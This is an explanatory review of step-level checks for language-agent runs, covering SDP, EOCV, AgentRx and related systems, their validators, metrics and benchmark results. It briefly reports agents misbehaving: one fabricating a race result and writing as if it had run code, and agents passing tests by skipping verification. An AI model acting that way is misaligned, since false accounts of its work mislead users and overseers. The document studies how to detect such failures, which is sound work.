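# Step-level natural-language checks for language-agent runs: do they make failures easier to locate and verify?

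## What does a final score leave out about an agent's failure?

When a language agent fails a long task, the usual score shows that the result was wrong but not how it went wrong. Step-level checks are meant to show how by examining the agent's work one step at a time. A person or program writes a statement in ordinary language that should be true at some point in the work, such as "the inventory contains a metal pot", and a person, program or language model then judges whether it is true.

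A language agent is a software system in which a language model carries out a task by using tools, such as a web browser or a company's order database. The model reads the task and picks an action. The tool returns some text, called the observation, which the system adds to what the model reads before it picks the next action. *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* (2025) describes this set-up and argues that it covers most agent work, from coding to conversations with users. The loop runs until the model submits an answer or hits a limit on steps, time or money. A run can take a handful of calls or thousands of steps, as Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) note in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*.

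A trajectory is the ordered record of the messages, actions, tool outputs and observations in one run. A step is one unit of the trajectory, usually an action and the observation that follows it. Papers divide trajectories into steps differently, so their step numbers are not always comparable. *Process Evaluation for Agentic Systems* (Gritta, Paul and colleagues, 2026), for example, counts every call to a model or tool as a step.

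In outcome evaluation, a grader compares the final result of a run with what the task required and returns a pass or a fail. The grader may be a set of software tests, a string comparison or an LLM judge, which is a language model prompted to assess a run or a step. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* separates the outcome from the agent's own report of it. For example, an agent may write that it has booked a flight, but the outcome is whether the reservation exists in the database. Process evaluation assesses the trajectory, meaning what the agent did during the run.

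### A lunch order that goes wrong

In an invented run, an office worker asks an agent to order one lunch for each person who has confirmed for Friday's workshop and to report the cost.

| Step | Action | Observation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Look up the workshop in the calendar | Friday at noon, with a link to a sign-up sheet |
| 2 | Open the sheet | 18 names: 14 "confirmed", 4 "declined" |
| 3 | Save a note: "18 people confirmed" | Note saved |
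| 4 | Look up the caterer's price | $12 per lunch |
| 5 | Order 18 lunches | Order accepted, $216 |
| 6 | Tell the user that 18 lunches are on order for $216 | None; the run ends |

The right order was 14 lunches for $168. A grader that compares the agent's order with the right number returns only a fail. The agent misread the sheet, and the error entered the record at step 3. After that, the agent worked correctly from the wrong number. It used the right price, multiplied correctly, and described the order accurately in its final message. Someone reading backwards from the fail would find the wrong order first, at step 5, and might well spend an hour investigating the ordering tool. The agent would have received the same fail if it had never found the sheet, or if it had crashed just before placing a correct order.

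Errors of this kind are common. *AgentRx* (Barke, Goyal and colleagues, 2026) annotated 170 failed runs in four groups, and a misread tool output was the decisive error in 20.5 to 34.1 percent of each group. In one case similar to the lunch order, a shopping assistant fetched a product record and reported 11 available T-shirt options, but that count did not match the record.

### What pass and fail run together

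A final score can hide large differences between failed runs. Gritta and colleagues gave several agents a question about Formula 1 that required finding one race, then the next race on the calendar, then the points of certain drivers. They scored the process with a checklist of yes/no questions. An agent built on o3-mini scored 25 out of 100 because it never looked up the calendar, made up the next race and wrote as if it had run code. An agent built on GPT-4.1-mini scored 97 because it followed the procedure almost to the end, then made a mistake in its reasoning about the drivers. Both got the answer wrong, so they would receive the same outcome score.

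An agent may fail a task because the task itself or its grading is flawed. Kirgis and colleagues read the logs of 13 models on the airline part of τ-bench, a test of customer-service agents, and found errors in 25 of its 50 tasks. These tasks had rules that contradicted the answer key, ambiguous instructions, or faults in the database or grading. After they removed those tasks, the average share of tasks that a model solved in all five attempts rose from 20.8 to 40.0 percent.

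A passing score can also hide problems in a run. In *AgentLens*, Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues (2026) classed 122 of 1,136 passing runs by coding agents (10.7 percent) as "Lucky Passes", in which the agent looped, retried blindly or skipped verification but still produced working code. The percentage depends on a cutoff in their quality score, so it is less certain than the existence of such runs. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026), a test of agents in business software, reports that grading only the final reply overstated success by 10.5 to 11.0 percentage points for four systems. Part of that gap comes from ignoring the final state of the records, which a better outcome grader could check without reading any steps.

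Anthropic warns against checking that an agent made particular tool calls in a particular order, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. It suggests that grading what the agent produced is often better. Kirgis and colleagues address a blunter objection to checking the process, that a win is a win. They answer that a test is meant to predict behavior elsewhere, and a success that depends on a shortcut may not be repeated if the environment changes slightly. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because Anthropic's warning applies to checks that prescribe actions, and a check can instead describe a state. For example, "The saved headcount equals the number of people marked confirmed" is true or false however the agent did its counting.

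### Adding a check to the run

That sentence is a condition, meaning a statement in ordinary language that should be true at or after a given step and that someone can judge true or false. *World State Generator* (2026) defines "predicate" in nearly the same words. A step-level check consists of a condition and the act of judging it at a particular step. The validator, which may be a program or a language model, judges the condition and returns a verdict of satisfied, violated or, in some systems, not applicable.

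After step 2 of the lunch run, a condition might read "the sign-up sheet for Friday's workshop is open", and the correct verdict is satisfied. The condition about the headcount is violated after step 3, and "the order contains one lunch for each confirmed person" is violated after step 5. The earliest violation points to the note. The wording of the conditions matters, because "the order matches the saved headcount" would have been satisfied at step 5 and would not have exposed the error.

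The agent may write each condition before acting, as in *State-Centric Decision Process* (Jeong, Masukawa and colleagues, 2026), or a second system may add conditions to a finished run, as AgentRx does.

The validator can also be wrong. A short program that counts the rows marked "confirmed" will get 14, but a language model that reads the same sheet may count 18 names and approve the note, repeating the agent's mistake. This error is called a false accept, where the validator returns "satisfied" although the condition does not hold. In a false reject, it returns "violated" although the condition holds.

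The idea is older than language agents. In the 1960s Robert Floyd and C.A.R. Hoare developed ways to prove programs correct from statements that must hold at given points, and *Applying "Design by Contract"* (Meyer, 1992) turned such statements into a practical method. Each routine has a precondition, which its caller must make true, and a postcondition, which the routine must make true, so the kind of condition broken shows whether the bug is in the caller or the routine. Barke and colleagues cite these contracts as the model for their own checks. The idea also draws on work on mathematical reasoning. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared models trained on final answers with models trained on the reasoning steps, using annotators to mark the first step with a major mistake. The two kinds got about equally many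 answers wrong. But among correctly answered problems, the best model trained by reinforcement learning directly on final answers still had faulty reasoning in 12.4 percent, against 3.8 percent for the best process-based method. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023) then found that a scoring model trained on step labels chose better solutions than one trained on outcomes, at every amount of training data tested. Agents are harder to check in one respect, because the correctness of a single action is less clear-cut than that of a line of algebra, as *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) points out. They are easier in another, because a check can use actions and tool outputs that anyone can inspect, a difference that *GroundEval* (2026) stresses, and doesn't have to rely on the model's written reasoning.

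### Four separate claims

Jeong and colleagues claim that their trajectories show where a run failed and how far it got, and that they let people audit the validator. Barke and colleagues present AgentRx partly as a way to reduce the work of human annotators, who spent 20 to 24 minutes on an average failed run. A system could succeed at one of these four things and fail at another.

1. Checks locate the error. For the lunch order, the system would have to name step 3. The usual test compares the step that a system names with the step that human annotators chose. A validator that let the note through and objected only to the order at step 5 would have detected the failure without locating it.

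2. Checks measure progress. Suppose the lunch run had six conditions, one per step, and the validator accepted two before the first violation. The run then scores two sixths. Whether that is a fair measure of the work done depends on how someone divided the task into conditions, because splitting one condition into three changes the fraction and leaves the run as it was.

3. People can audit the validator. If the record keeps each condition, its verdict and the observation behind it, a second reader can decide whether the verdict was right. This makes errors findable, which is different from making them rare. It also depends on what the record contains: Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, show that a single missing field can leave a rule undecidable, however many events the log holds. Had the log noted that the agent opened the sheet but not what the sheet contained,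 nobody could later judge the number 18.

4. People review runs better with checks than without them. Only an experiment with reviewers can establish this, by comparing their speed and accuracy in the two conditions. Even a correct list of violations may be too long to help, and a mistaken one could send a reviewer to the wrong step.

### Precision, recall and kappa

The evidence on these claims repeatedly refers to precision, recall, false rejects and false accepts. Suppose a validator checks 100 conditions, 20 of which are violated. It flags 25 as violated, 15 of them correctly. Its precision is the share of its flags that are correct, 15 out of 25, or 60 percent. Its recall is the share of real violations it caught, 15 out of 20, or 75 percent. The ten wrong flags are false rejects, and the five missed violations are false accepts.

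Recall alone can make a judge that flags many runs look accurate. In *trajectory-judge*, Mohammadi (2026) built a simulated refund desk and inserted single faults into correct runs, such as a refund issued without the required eligibility check. Four of the six fault types left the agent's final reply identical. An LLM judge that read only the request and the reply flagged 34 to 76 percent of those faulty runs, depending on the type, but it flagged the fault-free originals just as often. When told to check every step, the same model flagged all the faults of those four types and none of 100 clean runs. This result supports checking steps, but it isn't evidence for written conditions, since the judge had none.

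Precision also depends on how rare faults are. Across all six types, the reply-only judge caught 61 percent of faults and flagged 33 percent of clean runs. If 50 of 1,000 runs were faulty, it would raise about 31 correct alarms and 314 wrong ones, a precision of 9 percent. The judge that checks each step raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but that is too few to rule out a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6 percent. At that rate, Mohammadi calculates, its precision would be only 55 percent.

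Cohen's kappa measures how far two people agree beyond what chance would produce. Let two annotators label 100 steps as faulty or sound. Both call 5 steps faulty and 85 sound, and they split on the other 10, five each way. They agree on 90 percent. But each of them calls 90 percent of steps sound, so two people labeling at random at those rates would already agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82 percent. Kappa divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that was possible beyond chance:

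κ = (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.44

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement between annotators, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Researchers use human labels to check whether a system found the right step, so a low kappa is a reason to doubt the labels themselves. Barke and colleagues had three annotators label the same 30 failed runs and found a mean kappa of 0.89 across the pairs of annotators.

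## How can an agent state a checkable condition before each step?

An agent can write down what should be true after its next action, act, and then compare the result with what it wrote. If the agent in the lunch order had first written "the saved headcount equals the number of people marked confirmed", it could have checked the number 18 against that condition. Jeong and colleagues designed the State-Centric Decision Process (SDP), published in May 2026, to follow this sequence.

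Their motive was mathematical. A Markov decision process, the standard model of an agent that acts repeatedly, consists of a set of states, a set of actions, and the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Methods for working out how much each action contributed to a result need these parts, but a web browser or code terminal returns only text. It doesn't provide a list of states, a rule for turning text into a state, confirmation that the state changed, or a signal that the task is done.

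Jeong and colleagues argue that nobody could list the states in advance, because the goal decides which differences matter. For example, if two shopping sessions have the same product page open but different items in the basket, the difference matters to an agent that has to pay but not to one that has to summarize the page. In SDP, the agent therefore writes the states during the run, as conditions in ordinary language.

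### Four operators and an attempt budget

SDP divides the agent's work among four operators. The goal of the task is itself a condition.

| Operator | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| PROPOSE | The current state and the goal | The next condition to aim for |
| REALIZE | The current state and the condition to aim for | An action |
| VALIDATE | The remaining conditions, in order, and the new observation | A whole number k: how many of those conditions, counted from the front, now hold |
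| REPLAN | The current state, the goal and the record so far | A new list of conditions that ends in the goal |

Before the agent acts, the system applies PROPOSE repeatedly, feeding each new condition back in, until it reaches the goal. The resulting plan lists conditions that should become true, without specifying which actions to take.

1. REALIZE picks an action for the first condition on the plan, and the environment returns an observation.
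2. VALIDATE compares the observation with the plan. If k is 1 or more, the system certifies the first k conditions, stores them with the action, and moves on to the next condition.
3. If k is 0, the attempt has failed, and REALIZE tries again for the same condition.
4. After b failed attempts in a row, where b is the attempt budget, REPLAN discards the uncertified part of the plan and writes a new one. The certified conditions stay.

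The loop ends when VALIDATE confirms that the goal has been met, or when the run reaches its limit on total steps. A bad action uses one attempt, but REPLAN runs only after a bad plan has used the whole budget of attempts.

VALIDATE returns a number because one action can satisfy several conditions, which Jeong and colleagues call a cascade. In their example, a plan's next two conditions are that the agent has computed an athlete's average pace and that it has derived the total distance from that pace. A single short program can do both. If VALIDATE could accept only the first condition, the agent would have to take another action to get a result it already had.

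### Boiling water

ScienceWorld is a text simulator in which an agent carries out school science experiments by typing commands. For the task of boiling water, Jeong and colleagues report that the language model wrote a plan of seven conditions, where the simulator's reference solution takes 36 actions. They do not list the seven, so the plan here is invented, apart from three conditions in roughly their wording (the second, sixth and seventh):

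1. The agent is in the kitchen.
2. The agent's inventory contains a metal pot.
3. The pot is in the sink.
4. The pot contains water.
5. The pot is on a lit stove.
6. The water has been heated to a boil.
7. The task score reaches 100.

| Attempt | Condition aimed for | Action | Observation | k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | Go to the kitchen | The agent is in the kitchen; the cupboard is closed | 1 |
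| 2 | 2 | Pick up the pot | The simulator rejects the command | 0 |
| 3 | 2 | Open the cupboard | The cupboard is open, with a metal pot inside | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | Pick up the pot | The pot is in the inventory | 1 |
| 5 | 3 | Turn on the tap | Water runs into the sink | 0 |
| 6 | 3 | Put the pot in the sink | The pot is in the sink and fills with water | 2 |
| 7 | 5 | Put the pot on the stove | The pot is on the stove, which is off | 0 |
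| 8 | 5 | Turn on the stove | The stove is broken | 0 |

At attempt 6, one action satisfies conditions 3 and 4, so the run skips ahead to condition 5. Every further attempt fails because the stove is broken. Once the budget runs out, REPLAN keeps the four certified conditions and writes new ones to follow them, perhaps "the agent is in the foundry" and "the pot is in a lit furnace", then the conditions for the boiling and the score.

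Attempts 3 and 5 count as failures, although the agent could hardly have skipped them. Opening a cupboard doesn't put a pot in the inventory. Conditions in ScienceWorld often take several actions to meet, and the simulator rejects many commands, so Jeong and colleagues set the limit there at 30 attempts, compared with 3 in their other tests.

The prompts also have to keep the model from planning around places that do not exist. The PROPOSE prompt lists the rooms the agent can reach, and the REPLAN prompt adds the targets the simulator has already rejected.

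### The Markov claim

A process has the Markov property if the present state tells you as much about what comes next as the whole history would. Jeong and colleagues prove a version of this for SDP. Write s for the latest certified state, P for the remaining plan, and h for everything that happened before s. Then the next certified state s′ satisfies

Pr(s′ | s, P, h) = Pr(s′ | s, P)

The proof assumes that the environment's response to an action depends on the earlier history only through s and P. The paper calls this assumption mild, but it can easily fail. Suppose the agent has just certified "the pot contains water" in two boil-water runs and has the same plan left in both. In one run, it switched on a working stove ten steps earlier, but no condition mentions that. Putting the pot on the stove now satisfies condition 5 in that run and fails in the other, so the outcome depends on history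 that s and P don't capture. The assumption holds only if the conditions cover everything that affects later steps, and nothing in the loop makes the agent write them that way.

The proof also assumes that REALIZE depends only on the current state and its target condition. The working system departs from this by adding every failed attempt to a history that later REALIZE calls receive, so that the model does not repeat itself. In ScienceWorld, the stored state also holds the latest observation, the room description, the inventory and a list of recent actions. This makes the assumption more plausible, but it also makes the state much more than a set of certified conditions. None of the task results depend on the Markov property, and Jeong and colleagues say they have not yet applied any of the methods it is supposed to allow.

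### Who writes the conditions and who judges them

SDP specifies what VALIDATE returns and leaves open how it decides. Jeong and colleagues tested the loop on five benchmarks, with very different validators.

| Test | Source of the conditions | Validator | Attempt budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| TravelPlanner: plan a trip within a budget and other limits | A fixed rule, from the number of days and cities | Python checks | 3 |
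| HotpotQA and MuSiQue: answer questions by chaining facts from several paragraphs | A language model, which splits the question into sub-questions | Filters for evasive answers, then a language model that checks the finding against the cited paragraph | 3 |
| AssistantBench: answer open questions from the web | A language model, in up to five research steps | One model call writes a finding from the evidence and another judges it | 3 |
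| ScienceWorld | A language model, in free wording | A program for rejected commands and finished tasks, and a language model for everything else | 30 |

In TravelPlanner, the agent is given the conditions instead of writing them. A three-day trip to one city always has 11 conditions and a seven-day trip to three cities always has 23, covering transport, lodging, each day's meals and attractions, the total cost and the final format. TravelPlanner therefore tests whether the agent can work through a good checklist in order, and gives no evidence that a model can write one.

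The ScienceWorld setup is the closest match to the general idea of stating a checkable condition before each step. Jeong and colleagues earlier used a fixed set of condition types, such as moving somewhere or acquiring an object, but dropped it because it was too brittle. The validator now receives the target condition, the action and the observation, along with whether the action changed the task score and whether the agent entered a new room.

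Each experiment uses a single model for every role that needs one, so the model that chooses an action also judges whether it worked. The same misreading can therefore affect both the action and the check, as happened when the lunch order's validator counted 18 names. A deterministic check of prices does not have this problem.

### Task results

Jeong and colleagues report the best overall result on all five tests among methods that need no extra training.

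| Test and measure | SDP (model) | Best rival listed (model) |
|---|---|---|
| ScienceWorld, average score | 59.16 (GPT-4) | 47.86 (GPT-4) |
| TravelPlanner, plans that pass every rule | 61.7% (Gemini-3.1-flash-lite) | 15.0% (same model); 44.4% (Gemini-2.5-Pro) |
| AssistantBench, accuracy | 31.8 (GPT-4o) | 28.3 (GPT-4o) |
| HotpotQA, exact match | 58.3 (GPT-4o) | 54.2 (GPT-4o) |
| MuSiQue, exact match | 41.4 (GPT-4o) | 34.2 (GPT-3) |

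The gap on TravelPlanner is the largest but gives the least evidence about checking. Before each choice, a program removes every option that would break one of the test's rules, including hotels with the wrong room type, restaurants the traveler has already visited, and anything the remaining budget can't cover. It then shows the model at most 30 options, cheapest first. Any option the model picks will pass validation, as Jeong and colleagues point out, so VALIDATE has almost nothing to catch. When they ran three older methods on the same model, 20 to 30 percent of the feasible tasks went over budget. Adding a price filter to those methods might have prevented many of these overruns, but no experiment in the paper tests this.

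More than a third of the trips failed even with the filters. The system can't change an earlier choice, so if the flights and hotels have used up the money, replanning only retries the same condition with no affordable options left.

The ScienceWorld comparison looks cleaner because every method used GPT-4 on the same 30 task types, but the rival's score of 47.86 is hard to trace. Jeong and colleagues say they took the rivals' scores from the original papers, and they attribute this one to *Plan-and-Act* (2025), whose experiments are on web-browsing tests. They also say in their appendix that *Plan-and-Act* reports only an overall score, yet their results table lists a score of 34.77 for it on long tasks. SDP's score of 50.41 on those tasks is their main evidence that the method helps more as tasks get longer.

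Other differences help one side or the other. In *SwiftSage* (2023), which set the 30-task protocol, agents using older methods had one or two complete solved runs of the same task type in their prompts, while SDP had no examples. But SDP's validator receives the change in score after each action, which is a direct hint about whether the action earned credit.

*World State Generator*, a follow-up by the same group, reran SDP on ScienceWorld with two open models of about 30 billion parameters. They scored 35.8 and 36.4, about the same as GPT-4 with ReAct in the original table. ReAct is a common method where the model writes a thought, acts, reads the result and repeats, with no separate check. The follow-up also found a weakness in how a prompted model repairs a plan. In 28 percent of one model's repairs on ScienceWorld, it reworded the condition that had just failed and changed the rest of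 the plan along with it. When the researchers trained a model on successful repairs and used it for REPLAN, that share fell to 7 percent, and the two scores rose to 44.4 and 46.8.

An invoice task from the follow-up's training data shows a good repair. The agent tries to meet the condition "the invoice has been submitted for payment", but the submission fails in the payment tool because the invoice is still a draft. VALIDATE records that observation without adding advice. The repaired plan keeps the failed condition and adds "the invoice has been approved" before it.

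The gains on the question-answering tests are smaller, and some of the competing methods are old. The best competing method listed for MuSiQue ran on GPT-3, and the best one on GPT-4o scored 31.2. The paper's results table lists a collection of 5 million paragraphs for both tests, but its appendix gives about 84,000 for MuSiQue. Finding the right paragraph should be much easier in the smaller collection. Jeong and colleagues trace about 76 percent of the MuSiQue failures to searches that did not find the evidence. In those cases, VALIDATE can reject each unsupported answer, but the agent has no better one to give.

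The ScienceWorld scores also quickly became dated. *As Expected?* (Zhu, Che and colleagues, November 2026) reports a score of 94.30 for plain ReAct with GPT-5.5. Its tests used 271 task instances and a limit of 70 actions, so the score isn't strictly comparable with 59.16, but it suggests that a strong current model needs much less help on these tasks than GPT-4 did.

### Does the checking cause the gain?

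An ablation removes one part of a system to see how much worse the rest performs. Jeong and colleagues report that without VALIDATE the ScienceWorld score drops from 59.2 to 15.7, the largest fall for any part they removed. But they did not run the agent without VALIDATE. They took the recorded runs and multiplied the scores by a factor:

estimated score = recorded score × (steps certified at the first attempt ÷ all certified steps)

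Suppose a run scored 60 and has ten certified steps, four of which VALIDATE accepted at the first attempt. The estimated score without VALIDATE is 60 × 0.4, or 24. This estimate counts all six rejected first attempts as errors that would have stayed in the run. If three of those rejections were wrong, an agent without VALIDATE would have kept three good results, and the formula would give 60 × 0.7, or 42. Any first attempt that VALIDATE wrongly accepted also counts as correct. The calculation therefore assumes that VALIDATE is right, which is a large part of what an ablation should test.

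On AssistantBench, the estimate adds no new information because the paper's ablation table already reports almost the same number. About 40 percent of the certified steps needed at least one retry, and 31.8 × 0.6 is 19.1, compared with 19.0 in the table.

The boil-water run shows a further problem with ScienceWorld. By attempt 6, VALIDATE has certified three conditions, but only the first of them on the first attempt, so the factor would be one third. Two of the three failed attempts were necessary preparation, and the agent's only real mistake was reaching for a pot in a closed cupboard. This agent uses VALIDATE to decide when to move on to the next condition, so it would run into trouble if VALIDATE always passed. An agent that doesn't follow a list of conditions doesn't need that signal. ReAct, which has no validator, scores 36.43 in the same paper, more than twice the estimate for SDP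 without VALIDATE.

Jeong and colleagues call their estimates optimistic because an uncaught error could lead to further errors. The estimates would be optimistic if every rejection were correct and the agent never noticed its own mistakes.

The estimates for the other parts use similar shortcuts. For REPLAN, the estimate is the score multiplied by the share of the plan that VALIDATE had certified when the attempt budget first ran out, which gives 27.5 on ScienceWorld. For cascades, the score is lowered if the extra actions the run would have needed exceed the step limit, which gives 32.0. The starting scores are also easy to misread, because the TravelPlanner column begins at 96.7 rather than the 61.7 percent pass rate, and the AssistantBench column is labeled "exact match" but begins at the accuracy of 31.8.

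*Verify-Backtrack Loop* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides better evidence from a related system, comparing the success rates of separate versions of an agent, one of them without its check. The agent keeps a stack of goals, with the whole task at the bottom and the current goal on top. Whenever the agent takes up a goal, an action fails or the situation changes materially, the model judges whether the goal still serves the task and is feasible now. If a prerequisite is missing, the agent adds it as a new goal.

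In one task, the agent had to settle a shared dinner bill through a payment app. It first tried to search the phone's contacts, but the phone app rejected the request because the agent had not logged in. The check identified the missing login, and the agent made logging in its next goal. It then passed all ten of the task's tests, while ReAct kept sending unauthorized or badly formed requests and passed one.

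Removing the check lowered the success rate in all 12 model-test combinations, by 0.6 to 11.2 percentage points. The smallest drop was one task out of 168. On the household test ALFWorld with a small open model, the version without the check did worse than plain ReAct (76.1 against 81.3 percent), which again suggests that planning by goals can hurt when nothing checks the goals. These results support checking before and during a run. They don't show how much SDP's own validator contributes, because Liu and colleagues mainly check whether a goal makes sense and is feasible, while VALIDATE checks whether an action has brought about a condition.

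### Expectations for a batch of actions

Zhu and colleagues use a similar idea to save money. ReAct calls the model once per action, and each call processes the task and the history again. An agent can instead write several actions in one call, but then it chooses the later ones without seeing the results of the earlier ones. Their method, expectation-observation consistency verification (EOCV), adds a short description of the expected result to each action in the batch.

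The model writes up to five actions at a time. After each action, the system compares the expectation with the observation. For text, it uses an embedding model, which converts passages with similar meanings into similar lists of numbers. The next action runs if the similarity is at least about 0.6, where 1 is a perfect match. For images, a vision-language model checks whether the picture fits the expectation. If the observation doesn't match the expectation, the system discards the remaining actions and the agent plans again from the latest observation.

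In a ScienceWorld run, the agent planned to put a glass cup in the oven, turn the oven on, wait and inspect it. The first command returned a message that the oven wasn't open. An agent without checks continued through its batch, turning on the empty oven, waiting and looking at it. With EOCV, the expectation "You move the glass cup to the oven" did not match the message, so the agent stopped and opened the oven.

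EOCV does not check actions meant to gather information, such as opening a drawer to see what is inside, because the agent can't predict the result. It carries them out without an expectation, then drops any later action in the batch that would change something, since the agent wrote that action before it had the new information. On average, 64 percent of actions in the text tests and 59 percent in the image test went unchecked for this reason, so EOCV leaves a much less complete record of conditions than SDP does.

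The table gives average reward on a scale from 0 to 100, then price-weighted token use relative to taking one action per call. Tokens are the units of text a model reads and writes. EB-Habitat is a household test in which the agent sees images.

| Method | ALFWorld | ScienceWorld | EB-Habitat |
|---|---|---|---|
| One action per call | 88.81 (1.00) | 89.37 (1.00) | 66.94 (1.00) |
| Batches without checks | 83.58 (0.57) | 82.56 (0.41) | 56.56 (0.38) |
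| Batches with EOCV | 88.56 (0.65) | 88.87 (0.69) | 67.77 (0.71) |

EOCV recovers nearly all of the reward that batching loses, and uses 29 to 35 percent fewer tokens than one action per call. Across 28 combinations of test, model and planning method, the average difference in reward between EOCV and one action per call was 0.05 points (95 percent confidence interval −0.34 to 0.43). Zhu and colleagues call this analysis exploratory because the combinations share models and tasks. Individual results vary more. With DeepSeek-V3.2 on ScienceWorld, for example, EOCV lost about two points.

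In the oven case, the simulator reported the failure in plain words, so a simpler rule might have been enough. Zhu and colleagues tested one that stops the batch only when the environment reports an error. EOCV scored 3.73 points higher on ALFWorld and 5.21 points higher on ScienceWorld, with one model tested on each, but it used more tokens. These gains of a few points are the best estimate of how much written expectations add to ordinary error messages.

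On ALFWorld with DeepSeek-V3.2, removing the expectations and the comparison from EOCV lowered the reward from 94.78 to 90.30, or from 127 solved tasks to 121. Writing an expectation for every action, including exploratory ones, left the reward unchanged but raised token use from 2.45 million to 3.96 million. Taking one action per call used 3.79 million, so EOCV's token savings depend on choosing which actions to leave unchecked.

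Zhu and colleagues caution that a met expectation does not show that the agent's strategy is right. In the lunch order, the agent could have written "the caterer accepts an order for 18 lunches". The caterer's acceptance would have met this expectation, but the order was still wrong. An expectation describes what the agent thinks its chosen action will do, so it can contain the same mistake as the action. A condition in SDP is derived from the goal before the agent picks an action, which gives it a better chance of catching such an error. To catch this one, the condition would have to refer to the sign-up sheet instead of repeating the number 18.

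### Before an irreversible action

EOCV compares results after an action, so it can stop the next mistake but, like SDP, can't undo the last one. *Action Verification through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (2026) puts the check before any action that changes something. Its system, BlackSwan, holds back code that would write to an outside service, identifies observable facts that would show the action to be wrong, and looks for them before letting the code run. For the lunch order, one such fact would be a sheet with fewer than 18 rows marked "confirmed". Asking only whether the caterer will accept the order would not direct the agent to the sheet.

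Some results are not visible immediately. A booking system may take a minute to show a new reservation, and a validator that checks too early would return a false reject. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) gives each tool action a postcondition whose verdict can be true, false or unknown. The validator may only read data, so it can safely check again until the system shows the result. SDP has no "unknown" verdict. Its k is 0 both when a condition is false and when the observation doesn't show whether it is true, and either case uses up an attempt.

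In software work, an agent can often state a condition that a test can check. In *ANTE*, Ge, Ruan and colleagues (2026) trained coding agents to write a forecast before every action of whether the check they were about to run would pass and whether the command would finish without an error. Running the code shows whether the forecast was right, so no language model has to judge it. During training, the largest agent's share of correct forecasts rose from 44 to 69 percent. That agent fixed 57.2 percent of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, compared with 51.0 percent for a matched agent trained without forecasts. Without the step-by-step rewards based on the forecasts, the figure was 54.2 percent, so part of the gain comes from using the forecasts as a training signal.

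These forecasts cover only what a test or an exit code can check. The agents also wrote a one-sentence summary of what they had established so far, which is closer to a condition in SDP. Ge and colleagues gave these summaries no direct training signal during reinforcement learning because nothing in their system could check them.

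## How can checks be added to a run recorded without them?

Most agents act without writing down what should be true afterwards, so their logs contain no conditions to check. To check a finished run, someone has to derive the conditions from a source such as the tools' specifications, the operator's rules, the user's request, the agent's plan or the run itself. The choice of source matters, as hypothetical conditions for the lunch order show. Suppose the agent had planned to order a lunch for every name on the sheet.

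| Source | Condition | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The ordering tool's specification | The order gives a whole number of lunches | Satisfied |
| Company policy | No order exceeds $500 without approval | Satisfied |
| The run so far | The saved headcount equals the number of rows marked "confirmed" | Violated at step 3 |
| The user's request | One lunch is on order for each person who confirmed | Violated at step 5 |
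| The agent's plan | The agent orders one lunch per name on the sheet | Satisfied |

AgentRx, the system that Barke and colleagues built for failed runs, draws mainly on the first three sources.

### From a raw log to a diagnosis

AgentRx works in six stages. Its term for a condition is a "constraint".

1. **Common format.** An adapter rewrites the log as a numbered list of steps, each containing one or more events with a role and a text. A new agent system needs only a new adapter. Barke and colleagues ran the rest of the code unchanged on 1,022 runs from MAST, an earlier collection of runs by multi-agent systems.
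2. **Global constraints.** A language model reads the tool schemas, which specify what each tool accepts and returns, and the operator's policy if there is one. It writes constraints that apply to every run. Microsoft's *Systematic debugging for AI agents* gives two examples: a tool must return valid JSON (a standard data format), and the agent must not delete data without the user's confirmation.
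3. **Dynamic constraints.** At each step, the model reads the task, the run so far and the global constraints, and adds constraints that apply only to this run. For example, a number the agent reports must match an earlier tool output.
4. **Checking.** For each step, AgentRx decides which constraints apply and whether they hold.
5. **Violation log.** It records each violation with its step number and the evidence.
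6. **Judgment.** An LLM judge reads the task, the whole run and the violation log, then names the critical failure step and the kind of failure.

The second stage can find only what the documents cover. In Barke and colleagues' tests, the τ-bench retail assistant had a policy document. Flash, which handles cloud-service incidents, and Magentic-One, which does open-ended web and file tasks, did not, so their constraints had to come from the tool schemas and the run. *Willful Disobedience* (2026) describes a stricter system, in which the model may extract only rules stated directly in the system prompt, tool schemas or user's task, and returns an empty list if it finds none. This guards against invented rules, but it would miss the T-shirt miscount described below unless some document required accurate counts.

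### The guard and the assertion

Each constraint has two parts. The guard determines whether the constraint applies at a given step, and the assertion determines whether it holds. Write T≤k for the run up to and including step k, and s_k for step k itself. For a constraint C:

G_C(T≤k, s_k) = 1 if C applies at step k, otherwise 0

Φ_C(T≤k, s_k) = SAT (satisfied) or VIOL (violated)

The evaluation combines them, with e as the supporting evidence:

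EVAL_C(k) = (SKIP, no evidence) if G_C = 0

EVAL_C(k) = (Φ_C, e) if G_C = 1

A guard limits a rule to the steps where it applies. Without one, a rule about confirming cancellations would have to be checked even at steps where the agent cancels nothing. In practice, the guard filters steps by features such as the step number, the role, the tool name and patterns in the text.

The assertion may be a short Python program or a question for a language model. Barke and colleagues give an example of such a question for the retail assistant. The constraint's guard selects steps where the assistant calls a tool that changes an order or an address. The model then judges three criteria, including whether the assistant described the change beforehand and whether the user explicitly agreed to it. It marks each criterion as a clear pass, a clear fail or unclear, and discards the unclear ones. The constraint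 is violated only if a clear fail remains, so it counts as satisfied even when all three criteria are unclear.

This rule reduces false rejects but increases false accepts. It also suits this check badly, because the model is instructed to treat missing evidence as unclear, and the check is meant to catch a missing "yes" from the user. A model that followed the instructions literally could approve an unconfirmed cancellation. The mistake would not appear in the violation log, which contains only violations.

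### Recounting the T-shirts

AgentRx generated a Python check of the shopping assistant's claim that 11 T-shirt options were available. Barke and colleagues don't give the correct number, so suppose the product record listed 12 variants, 10 of them available.

1. The guard matches, because this is step 7, the assistant is speaking and the message mentions T-shirts.
2. The program looks for a number directly before the word "available" and finds 11.
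3. It searches backwards through the run for the latest result of the product-lookup tool.
4. It counts the variants whose "available" field is true and gets 10.
5. It compares 11 with 10 and returns false, so AgentRx logs a violation at step 7.

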